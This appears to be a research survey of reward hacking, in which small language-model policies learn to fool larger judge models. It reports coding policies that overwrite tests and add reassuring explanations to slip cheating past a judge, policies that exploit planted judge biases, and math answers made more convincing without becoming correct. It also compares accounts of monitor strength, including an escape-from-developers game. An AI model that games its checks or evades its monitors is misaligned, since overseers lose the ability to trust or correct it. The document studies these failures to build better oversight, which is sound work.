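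A KL penalty may not help as much as developers hope, either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but quality at any given distance from that point was no better than without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They note that this result could depend on their settings.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. More data gave better results, but they found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average quality is at most

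σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among all possible responses and p is the share of those responses that suit a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the term with M, sets the limit.

K limits the gain in average quality because the starting policy chooses responses without any information about their quality. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy K nats away from the starting policy can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K).

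The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy learns nothing from the comparisons about any other response, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A small correction for cases where no compared response suits the prompt changes 2pM to 1 + 2pM.

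If 1 percent of responses suit a given prompt, the limit on the gain with 600 comparisons is 2.3σ, and moving more than 2.6 nats from the starting policy can't raise that limit. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the limit not quite doubles to 4.2σ, and moving up to 8.7 nats from the starting policy can be useful.

The formula gives an upper limit on quality but doesn't predict a decline. Once the comparisons are used up, increasing K doesn't change the limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the limit. In that case, the monitor gives each response the best possible estimate of its quality from the data, so a policy's average score always equals its average quality and overoptimization can't happen. Real reward models don't estimate quality this well, and the theory doesn't describe the effects of their errors.

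Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard for quality. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used each one to select among 8,192 responses per prompt from a 4-billion-weight policy, and recorded the highest average quality reached at any strength of selection. A linear fit in √log M explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, depending on the setting. A linear fit in log M did nearly as well, and slightly better in two settings with noisy labels. Linear fits in M or √M were much worse. So the peak clearly rises very slowly with more data, though the evidence for the exact formula is weaker.

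The researchers only selected among the 4-billion-weight policy's responses or reweighted them, without training the policy. The reward models were also no larger than the policy, so the experiment can't show how well a much stronger monitor would do.

The proof has a more basic limitation for that question. It assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so learning that one response is good reveals nothing about a similar one, and that everything the monitor knows about quality comes from the comparisons. If M is zero, the formula gives a maximum gain of zero. But a judge prompted with only instructions has seen no comparisons, and selecting with it can still improve answers because of what it learned in earlier training. A more capable monitor should be able to recognize faults in responses unlike any it has seen labeled, which the proof rules out by assumption.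 The limit therefore applies only to what a monitor can learn from preference data, and a strong judge could exceed it.

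## Small language models trained against much larger judges

Wong and colleagues' coding experiment is the most direct test of whether a small policy can learn to get cheating past a far more capable judge. Its judge has almost sixty times as many weights as the policy.

### The coding task and its loophole

The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. It solved about 20 percent of them before training. It answered without writing out its reasoning first, so the judge saw everything it wrote. The loophole was that a program could replace the tests with its own. The prompt mentioned how the tests would be called but didn't mention replacing them.

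*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used no planted examples of cheating, which Lyu and colleagues had needed. In a pilot, the untrained policy cheated or tried to in only 0.09 percent of its answers, or about one answer every four training steps. That was enough for the policy to find the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every unmonitored run, and the trained policies cheated on 79 percent of test problems.

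Because Wong and colleagues built the loophole themselves, they could label every answer exactly. They ran each program against the real tests and counted it as cheating if it passed only its own version of the tests. Developers in ordinary training don't have such labels. They usually don't know which loopholes exist, and the cheating they face is probably more varied.

The researchers repeated each setting with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. A run counted as cheating if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones. It also counted if the policy gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before training, because some policies avoided penalties by writing programs that did nothing useful.

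### A judge that missed a third of the cheating

The instructions for the judge, Qwen3 235B, did not mention this loophole, but they warned it not to trust comments and explanations and told it to look at what an answer actually did.

Wong and colleagues calibrated the judge on 1,577 answers, some from the untrained policy and some from policies that had learned to cheat when trained without a monitor. They chose a threshold to keep wrongful flags to at most 5 percent of acceptable answers. At that threshold, the judge flagged 3.5 percent of acceptable answers and 67.3 percent of cheating ones. Its static accuracy was 85.7 percent, but it accepted about 33 percent of cheating answers from the start.

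This was high enough to make cheating attractive even if the policy learned nothing about the judge. Passing the tests earned 3.0 on top of 0.5 for compiling, and a flag cost 3.0, so a cheating program earned 0.5 if the judge caught it and 3.5 if not:

average reward for cheating = 0.673 × 0.5 + 0.327 × 3.5 ≈ 1.48

By the time cheating rose sharply, the policy could solve about 35 percent of its problems. An honest attempt then earned an average reward of about 1.55, or 1.45 after subtracting the penalties for wrong flags. Cheating earned about as much as honest work overall, and about three times as much on problems the policy couldn't solve. Under these conditions, a policy could keep cheating without fooling the judge any more often than cheating programs did at the start.

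Most of the ten monitored runs kept cheating, compared with all of the unmonitored ones. Once the researchers closed the loophole, the policies trained with the judge solved 12.7 percent of the test problems, slightly more than the untrained policy and far fewer than policies trained without a loophole.

Wong and colleagues also trained policies against simulated monitors to find out how much the pattern in the judge's errors mattered. They made these monitors 90, 70 or 50 percent accurate by flipping a random share of the true labels. A policy can't exploit errors that are random. The 90 and 70 percent monitors did at least as well as the judge at suppressing cheating and at letting the policy learn to program.

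The 70 percent monitor is the better comparison. It missed 30 percent of cheating, about as much as the judge did at the start, and wrongly flagged 30 percent of honest answers. By the same arithmetic, cheating earned about 1.40 on average and an honest attempt only 0.65, so the policy had a stronger incentive to cheat under this monitor than under the judge. If this monitor still did no worse than the judge, the judge's errors were probably more harmful than one would expect from their number.

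### Telling learned evasion from existing errors

Wong and colleagues define evasion as learning to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy. On the first three seeds, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent during training, which is one sign of evasion.

Some of this drop would have happened without evasion. Only about 37 percent of the calibration answers were cheating, and the judge was much worse at recognizing cheating than honest work. If a policy switched entirely to the same kinds of cheating, the judge's accuracy would fall from 86 to 67 percent because no honest answers would be left to get right. The actual fall was considerably larger, so the cheating had probably become harder to spot.

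To find out what had changed, the researchers had a language model read answers from the monitored runs alongside comparison answers and list recurring traits. After merging similar traits and removing poor ones by hand, they tested 72. Another model marked which traits appeared in each answer from within 40 steps of the point where cheating began to rise sharply.

Two comparisons separate learned evasion from weaknesses the judge already had. If the judge misses cheating more often when a trait is present, the trait points to a weakness. If the trait is also more common in cheating from monitored runs than from unmonitored ones, training against the judge may have taught the policy to use it. Code comments met only the first condition. The judge missed more cheating in heavily commented programs, but comments made up 26 percent of the code in monitored cheating, compared with 33 percent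 in unmonitored cheating.

Explanations and reassuring test output met both. The table shows how common several traits were among cheating answers.

| Trait | Unmonitored runs | Runs with the judge | Judge's accuracy when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5.4% | 29.0% | Lower |
| Test output labeled by example | 4.8% | 20.5% | Lower |
| Message that all tests passed | 0.0% | 2.1% | Lower |
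| Answer begins directly with code | 89.9% | 63.8% | Lower |
| Admission that the code is broken or inefficient | 41.7% | 5.6% | Higher |
| Closing paragraph of doubts about the code | 12.1% | 3.0% | Higher |

The share of prose in these answers also rose from 10 to 22 percent. Explanations could sway the judge even though it was instructed not to rely on them.

Without a monitor, two in five cheating answers included a comment that the code was broken, incomplete or inefficient. The judge caught such answers more often, and training with its penalties nearly eliminated them, which was the largest change in what the policies wrote.

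But not every change helped the policy. Answers that began directly with code became less common, even though the judge was worse at catching cheating in them. The correlations between the traits and whether the judge caught the cheating are also very weak. The correlation for having an explanation after the code was −0.033. The strongest in the table, for admitting faults, was 0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. These traits show how the policies' writing changed, but no single one explains much of the judge's decline. The policies may have benefited from combinations of traits, or from features that aren't on the list.

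In Wong and colleagues' other two tasks, the same judge missed most cheating even before training, so the policies had little need to learn evasion. In one task, the policy gave medical advice and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The judge flagged only 14 percent of such answers in its calibration test. In the other, the policy wrote biographies and earned extra reward for including many facts. Policies trained with the judge still invented details freely, and the share of their claims that a reference article supported fell from 23 percent before training to 9 percent. The judge had caught only 29 percent of such answers beforehand, while wrongly flagging 25 percent of the others. Later changes to the monitoring reduced cheating in both tasks.

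### Four judges with similar test scores

Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with three other judges, using the same instructions. Before training, the four scored as follows.

| Judge | Weights | Static accuracy | False acceptance rate | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 85.7% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 87.1% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
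| GLM 5.1 | 754 billion | 85.2% | 33.0% | 4.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 92.3% | 12.9% | 4.7% |

The judges that ranked higher on a general index of model ability tended to lose less accuracy during training, and the policies trained against them cheated less. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 are the most informative pair because their accuracy before training was almost identical. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained against Qwen3 235B, a difference that the judges' accuracy before training could not have predicted.

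This is encouraging for stronger monitors, but four judges are too few to establish a trend, and Wong and colleagues say that more need testing. Kimi K2.5 also started with an advantage, missing less than half as much cheating as GLM 5.1 before training. A judge that keeps cheating rare loses less accuracy partly because it continues to see mostly honest answers, which all four judges usually got right. Judges that the policy had never trained against also did worse on its answers, which suggests that the judges shared some weaknesses.

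Letting a judge reason before scoring did not reliably help. At the end of training, Qwen3 235B was more accurate with reasoning than without it, but GLM 5.1 was less accurate. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 seemed more easily swayed by comments that justified replacing the tests. Even for Qwen3 235B, explanations became more strongly associated with missed cheating (a correlation of −0.089 instead of −0.033), although many other traits lost some or all of their association with misses. Reasoning was limited to about 1,000 tokens for Qwen3 235B and 2,000 for GLM 5.1, so a higher limit might have given different results.

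A judge's knowledge of the loophole may matter as much as its general ability. In *Steering RL Training*, the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its instructions listed replacing the tests as one form of cheating to look for. It caught about 85 to 95 percent of cheating during training, but flagged so many honest answers that its overall accuracy was only about 50 percent. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against cheating, but the trained model improved much less at programming. When the researchers removed flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs.

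The pilot used only three seeds and half as many training steps, so policies had less time to find the judge's weaknesses. Still, the later experiment tested judges that were told little about what to look for. A judge of the same size with a precise description of the loophole might have been harder to fool, though a developer who could write that description would usually fix the loophole instead.

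### Judges with a planted preference

It is easier to see when a policy starts exploiting a judge's bias if the bias is already known. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-4B, but with 27-billion-parameter judges. One judge graded each answer against a list of criteria. Another added a bonus to the score if the answer contained a single irrelevant feature, which was either particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. The score without the bonus served as the gold standard.

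The researchers tried each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. After training with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on a set of health questions, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

As the Price equation would predict, exploitation began sooner when the feature was already associated with good answers. In the instruction-following task, the odds of the rewarded words appearing were slightly higher in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and the policy started exploiting them at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478.

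Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without exploitation, the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus within the training time. In all eight settings, the larger model was following its instructions when it rewarded the feature. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a small policy can find a large judge's preference, but not how often large judges have such preferences without being instructed to.

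### A policy and a judge that start from the same model

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. The policy and the judge both started as Qwen3-4B. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school math problems from GSM8K and judged them without seeing the correct solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers the judge had accepted over rejected answers to the same problem.

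The judge was no larger than the policy, but it was potentially much better at solving the problems. The policy had to answer in a short format that left little room for reasoning, and it got only about 21 percent of problems right. The same model solved about 93 percent when it worked out its own answer without seeing the policy's. The judge was instructed to solve each problem independently, but it apparently made little use of that ability when it was shown an answer.

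On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the share that were correct barely changed, from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. Accepted wrong answers therefore grew from about 51 percent of all answers to more than 70 percent. The policy was wrong as often as before, which rules out the harmless explanation that it had fixed its obvious faults and left only the subtle ones.

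The judge might also have become more lenient, since training changed it. To check, Zhou gave the new answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, and its false acceptance rate also rose sharply. The same thing happened with a larger policy and judge. These results come from a smaller set of 128 problems, with three runs at each size.

| Size of policy and judge | Correct answers, before and after | Frozen judge's false acceptance rate, before and after |
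|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 31% → 30% | 65% → 89% |
| 8 billion weights | 32% → 33% | 44% → 93% |
| 14 billion weights | 42% → 39% | 60% → 89% |

The results with larger models show that the problem isn't limited to a particularly weak judge. The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest of the three before training and accepted the largest share of wrong answers afterwards. But the larger judges were paired with larger policies, so these runs don't test the effect of a wider gap between policy and judge.

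A control run shows that the errors became more convincing because the judge chose which answers to prefer, not because of preference training itself. Zhou kept the same problems and training method but preferred answers that matched the correct solution, regardless of the judge's verdict. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy moved by less than 1 point. In the corresponding runs with the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

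The accepted wrong answers were neatly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. They became shorter on average, whereas the cheating programs in Wong and colleagues' experiment gained explanations. Both changes made answers more acceptable to a judge, so there may be no single writing style that developers can watch for.

How much harm this does depends heavily on how often the policy is wrong, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the 4-billion-weight policy reason at length, it started at 84 percent accuracy, and after training the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy was about 9 points. The judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. The 74-point gap in the main experiment is not typical of a model doing school mathematics, because the policy's low accuracy there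 came from a restriction Zhou imposed. That gap is more relevant to problems near the limit of what a policy can do.

Other models gave less uniform results. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose in three of five runs, from about 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent, while accuracy hardly changed. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge initially accepted only 13 percent of its policy's wrong answers, so training had fewer errors to reinforce.

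Zhou also tested selection by a larger judge, without training. A policy with 1.7 billion weights wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the judge was the same model as the policy, its acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their true success rate by 59 percentage points. With a judge of 8 billion weights, the excess was 38 points, so choosing among just 16 answers was enough to make even the larger judge badly overestimate their quality.

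## Whether the monitor's lead over the policy decides the outcome

In Zhou's test with coding problems, both judges overestimated the programs they picked, but the 8-billion-parameter judge did so by less than the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The larger model may simply have been a better judge, or its lead over the policy may have helped. The smaller judge was the same model as the policy, so it had no lead. Replacing the judge changed both judging ability and the lead, so the test can't show which one mattered.

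*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) contrasts these two explanations. In the gap account, the difference in capability between monitor and policy determines how quickly and how thoroughly the policy learns to fool the monitor during training. In the judge account, both depend on the monitor's own quality. If the gap account is right, developers can use a mediocre monitor with a sufficiently weak policy, but will need a better one as the policy improves. If the judge account is right, even a weak policy can learn to exploit a mediocre monitor's errors.

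Most experiments can't separate the effect of the judge's lead over the policy from the effect of the judge's own ability. If one policy trains against several judges, the best judge always has the largest lead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their policy did hack a weakened judge faster, but weakening the judge reduced its ability as well as its lead.

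Holding the judge fixed and varying the policy is more informative. Zhou and colleagues found that the same grader catches far more of a weak model's errors than a strong model's, which is probably the best evidence for the gap account. But none of their models had trained against a grader, and policies of different ability also differ in other ways, such as how often they are wrong. A crossed design, which trains several policies against several judges, would include some pairings with similar gaps but different judges, and others with a larger gap but a worse judge. The two accounts make opposite predictions about the pairings with a larger gap but a worse judge.

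### A model of the gap

Engels and colleagues give the gap account a mathematical form. Each player in their oversight games has a rating for general ability and another for skill at the game. Below some minimum level of general ability, a player is hopeless at the game and a little more ability doesn't help. Above some maximum, the player has mastered the game and more ability doesn't help either. In between, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. On that sloping part,

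Guard's lead in the game = constant + m_G × Guard's general ability − m_H × Houdini's general ability

where m_G and m_H are the slopes for the Guard (the monitor) and the Houdini (the policy trying to get past it). The lead then determines the Guard's chance of winning through the Elo formula.

In this model, if the slopes are equal, only the difference in general ability matters, as in the gap account. If m_H is zero, the policy's ability has no effect, as in the judge account.

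Suppose a Guard leads by 400 points in the game and wins 91 percent of the time. Both players then gain 400 points of general ability. If their slopes are equal, the Guard still wins 91 percent of the time. If the Houdini's slope is 1 and the Guard's is only 0.2, the Guard's lead shrinks to 80 points and it wins 61 percent of the time, although the gap in general ability hasn't changed.

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games. In debates, and in a simulation where an AI tries to escape its developers, the Houdini's skill hardly changed with general ability while the Guard's rose, which roughly fits the judge account. In Mafia, a party game with a hidden culprit, both rose, but the Guard's rose faster. The most worrying result came from a coding game in which one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. The Houdini's slope was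 steep and the Guard's was nearly flat. But stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their hidden flaws worked, and their working flaws were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker Houdinis.

These slopes describe players that were told to evade or detect but never trained against each other. Training against a fixed Guard could make a Houdini better at the game without raising its general ability, as happened with the Go adversaries. The model has no term for this effect.

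### Twelve pairings

Wang trained two policies against eight judges, covering 12 of the 16 possible pairings with two to four runs each. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, which solved 33 and 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after some fine-tuning. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Each judge read the problem and the policy's solution, without being given the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO with no KL penalty, for 150 to 250 steps.

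To measure a judge's quality before training, Wang used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The capability gap compares this with the policy's accuracy at solving problems:

capability gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

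For each pairing, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge initially passed 80 percent of correct answers, and then tracked its false acceptance rate. The depth of fooling is the rise in that rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

depth = (false acceptance rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

A depth of 0 means the judge is no worse than it was at the start, and a depth of 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. With the smaller policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16 percent of wrong answers to 47 percent. That is a rise of 31 percentage points out of a possible 84, or a depth of 0.37.

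The table lists the pairings from largest gap to smallest, with gaps calculated using Wang's formula. The final depth is the average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy's weights | Capability gap | Judge's AUC | Steps to a depth of 0.3 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 billion | 2.75 | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 billion | 2.38 | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
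| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5 billion | 2.29 | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 billion | 1.87 | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5 billion | 1.86 | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5 billion | 0.41 | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 billion | 0.39 | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
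| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |

The final depths don't change steadily as the gap shrinks, and they correlate more strongly with the AUC. The rank correlation between depth and AUC is −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Between depth and the gap it is −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34), so there may be no relationship. Neither the AUC nor the gap is clearly correlated with the pace of fooling.

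Before running the pairings with the 3-billion-weight Qwen judge, Wang picked two comparisons for which the gap account and the judge account predict different results. One compares the smaller policy paired with the Qwen 3B judge (a gap of 2.40) to the larger policy paired with the Qwen 7B judge (a gap of 1.49). Under the gap account, the 3B judge should take at least as long to reach a depth of 0.5, because it has the larger lead. But the smaller policy brought the 3B judge to that depth after 26 steps, while the larger policy took 90 steps with the 7B judge.

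A depth of 0.5 is an awkward threshold, though, because it is just above the level where the 7B judge settled, and one of the four runs with that judge never reached it. At a depth of 0.3 the ratio is 2.6, which still counts strongly against the gap account. The other planned comparison also counts against it, since runs with the larger-gap judge reached a depth of 0.5 about 1.9 times sooner.

#### What the policies learned

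The judges' rising acceptance did not reflect better mathematics. No pairing's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points at any evaluation, and with weak judges accuracy fell sharply. The smaller policy ended at 2 percent accuracy with the OLMo 1B judge, which by then accepted practically all of its answers. Wang also trained both policies with rewards based on the correct answers. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so its lack of progress in the other runs was due to the judges. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with a perfect reward, so perhaps it couldn't have learned much from any judge in so short a run.

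The accepted wrong answers were fluent and confident. Wang classified 220 of them by their first error, which was a wrong setup in 127 and an arithmetic mistake in 54. The Qwen 7B judge accepted one answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A model of that size can surely add three small numbers, so arithmetic ability wasn't what limited the judge.

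#### Does the policy's ability matter?

Four of the judges graded both policies, so the policies can be compared with the judge held fixed. If the gap account is right, the more able policy should fool a judge sooner and more deeply. With the Qwen 3B judge, the larger policy took longer to reach a depth of 0.3 and ended at 0.65, compared with 0.82 for the smaller policy. It also took longer with the Llama 3B judge. With the Qwen 7B judge, the larger policy reached a depth of 0.5 sooner, but the two policies were about level at 0.3.

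The final depths with the Qwen 7B judge were also the same after Wang corrected for right answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. These results fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a policy's size had little effect on overoptimization.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a wider range of policy sizes. It trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights to answer medical questions, always with GPT-4o-mini checking the answers against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models served as the gold standard. The larger policies gave better answers, but the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as met, and that share grew at a comparable rate for all three policies.

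Wang also tested one judge smaller than its policy, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. The policy fooled this judge no sooner than the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge. But this is a poor test of a weaker judge, because the small model solved nearly as many problems as the policy, 58.5 percent compared with 61. The final depth for the 1.5B judge was also so close to 1 that the smaller judge could hardly have done worse.

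### Why the data can't settle it

Wang concludes that 12 pairings can't separate the two accounts. The capability gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy, so ranking by gap and ranking by AUC give the same order within the seven pairings that use the smaller policy and within the five that use the larger one. Only comparisons between these groups can distinguish the two measures. The correlation with depth is 0.38 stronger for AUC than for the gap, but the interval for that difference just reaches zero. The interval is probably also too narrow, because it treats pairings that share judges and policies as independent.

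The AUC also depends partly on the policy being judged. Wang measured it on each policy's own answers, and all four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For the Llama 3B judge, it fell from 0.762 to 0.697. This matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that a better policy's mistakes are harder to spot, so the AUC used to represent the judge's quality already includes some of the gap. The measure of the gap is also a little odd because it subtracts the policy's skill at solving problems from the judge's skill at recognizing right answers. Wang recorded problem-solving skill for only two of the judges, so the gap could not be measured by solving skill across all of them.

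Finally, AUC may not be the best description of a judge. Wang looked for other measurements that could be taken before training to predict the final depth, and picked the most promising of eight. Wang then tested it and AUC on three judges that were not used in the search. AUC ordered their final depths correctly and the new measurement did not, but with only three judges, a random guess would be right one time in six.

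A more decisive experiment would need policies that differ much more in ability, including some clearly better at the task than their judges. It would also need judges with similar AUC but different skill at solving the task. So far, the evidence favors the judge account where the judge is at least as able as the policy. Neither account has been fairly tested where the policy is more able.

### Judges of creative writing

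Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of the policy and the judge on a task without right answers, writing short stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the gold standard, using 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which readers' votes indicated the better one. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on this model's judgments. During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO moved the policy toward the judge's choice.

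Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion weights, the best judge was the largest, at 14 billion. Across the study, doubling the size of a judge that answered without reasoning was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the policy. A policy with that advantage would win about 69 percent of comparisons.

But the judge didn't have to be stronger than the policy for a good result. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a judge half its size reached the highest rating, 1736, while the 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge peaked at 1719. At least on this measure, a stronger policy made up for a weaker judge.

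Answer-Only judges gave a verdict immediately, while Thinking judges reasoned first. At every size, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed test set. But the Answer-Only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 Elo points across all eight. One Thinking judge also trained a better policy when it was 79.2 percent accurate than it did after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent.

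One result supports the view that the monitor's lead over the policy decides the outcome. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best rating around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training, around step 460. We would expect this order if stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But with an Answer-Only judge of the same size, the largest policy was still near its best at step 450, so how much the policy's ability matters may depend heavily on the kind of judge.

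There are good reasons to be wary of the comparison between the two kinds of judge. The gold standard was itself an Answer-Only model, so it may share biases with the Answer-Only judges that learned from it. The two kinds also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it chose the Answer-Only side in 42, about half. And in one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the Answer-Only side opened with the same line, which most readers would probably consider bad writing. The benefit of size is open to similar doubt, because every judge learned to imitate the gold standard and a larger judge may simply imitate it better.

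### Accurate judges that policies still exploited

There is also evidence against the simplest version of the judge account, in which a more accurate judge is always harder to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer against the correct one. Since such programs often reject correct answers in an unusual format, a language model with 1.5 billion weights rechecked the answers the program rejected.

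They tried two models for the second look, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a fine-tuned version of it that Lyu and colleagues later tested. On a fixed test set, the fine-tuned version recognized 62 percent of the correct answers that the program had missed, compared with 49 percent for the original, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. In training, the reward from the fine-tuned version shot up after about 450 steps, while the true quality of the answers, as graded by GPT-4o, collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content. This did not happen with the original model.

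Both models were the same size and faced the same policy, so a difference in size can't explain the outcome. The better test score didn't help. Wang thinks the relationship between AUC and depth applies only to judges used as released, without fine-tuning for verification.

Direct tests clearly showed that the original model had weaknesses, so Huang and colleagues suspected that their 7-billion-weight policy wasn't strong enough to exploit them. But a much smaller policy, which Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned on planted worthless answers, did exploit the same model in one run. The larger policy may therefore have been strong enough but not in the habit of producing such answers.

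Huang and colleagues also tested how often judges of up to 72 billion weights accepted 13 kinds of worthless answer. Larger models accepted fewer on average, with some large exceptions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2 percent of the answers, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model of the same size specialized in mathematics, accepted 12 percent. Answers that claimed to be correct but showed no working fooled the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model 16.6 percent of the time but never fooled the 14-billion-weight one. A 3-billion-weight version of xVerify supervised the 7-billion-weight policy without any sign of exploitation. Lyu and colleagues' policies had also failed to exploit the smallest version of xVerify.

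Test scores can still be useful, however. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for models that check solutions in mathematics and engineering, reports that a verifier's score explained 94 percent of the variation in how well 8-billion-weight policies did after training with it, and 92 percent for 14-billion-weight policies. This is a much closer relationship than the other results suggest. Both findings may hold because a benchmark can separate good verifiers from bad ones over a wide range but fail to rank two that score about the same. *PRIME* also measured how capable the policies became, which isn't the same as how many faulty answers the verifiers let through.

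### How much a lead in size buys

A developer can increase a monitor's lead by enlarging the monitor or shrinking the policy, but in Wang's data only enlarging the monitor helped. Against the smaller policy, replacing the Qwen 3B judge with the 7B one took the judge from about 6 times the policy's size to 15 times, and cut the final depth from 0.82 to 0.37. Keeping the 7B judge and replacing the larger policy with the smaller one raised the lead from about 5 times to 15, but made no real difference to the depth.

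Within each model family, the larger judge did better. Depth was 0.83 with the smaller Llama judge and 0.67 with the larger one, and it fell from 0.99 to 0.85 with the OLMo judges. Wong and colleagues likewise found that more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training.

Size predicts the outcome much less well across model families. Three judges each had about 15 times as many weights as the smaller policy, but their final depths were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The OLMo judge did slightly worse than a Qwen judge less than half its size. Even for the best of the three, the share of wrong answers accepted nearly tripled from start to end, against a policy that could solve only a third of the problems. These leads are much smaller than the nearly sixtyfold lead in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, and Wang's results don't show whether the differences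 between families would shrink with a lead that large.

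## Fooling a stronger monitor the policy never trained against

In Wang's experiments and most of the others so far, the policy was trained on the verdicts of the monitor it learned to fool. A monitor that only screens a deployed model's outputs may give the policy no feedback. Developers also have a reason to keep a monitor out of training. *When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that training against a monitor might not fix a policy's motives and could instead favor deception that is harder to detect.

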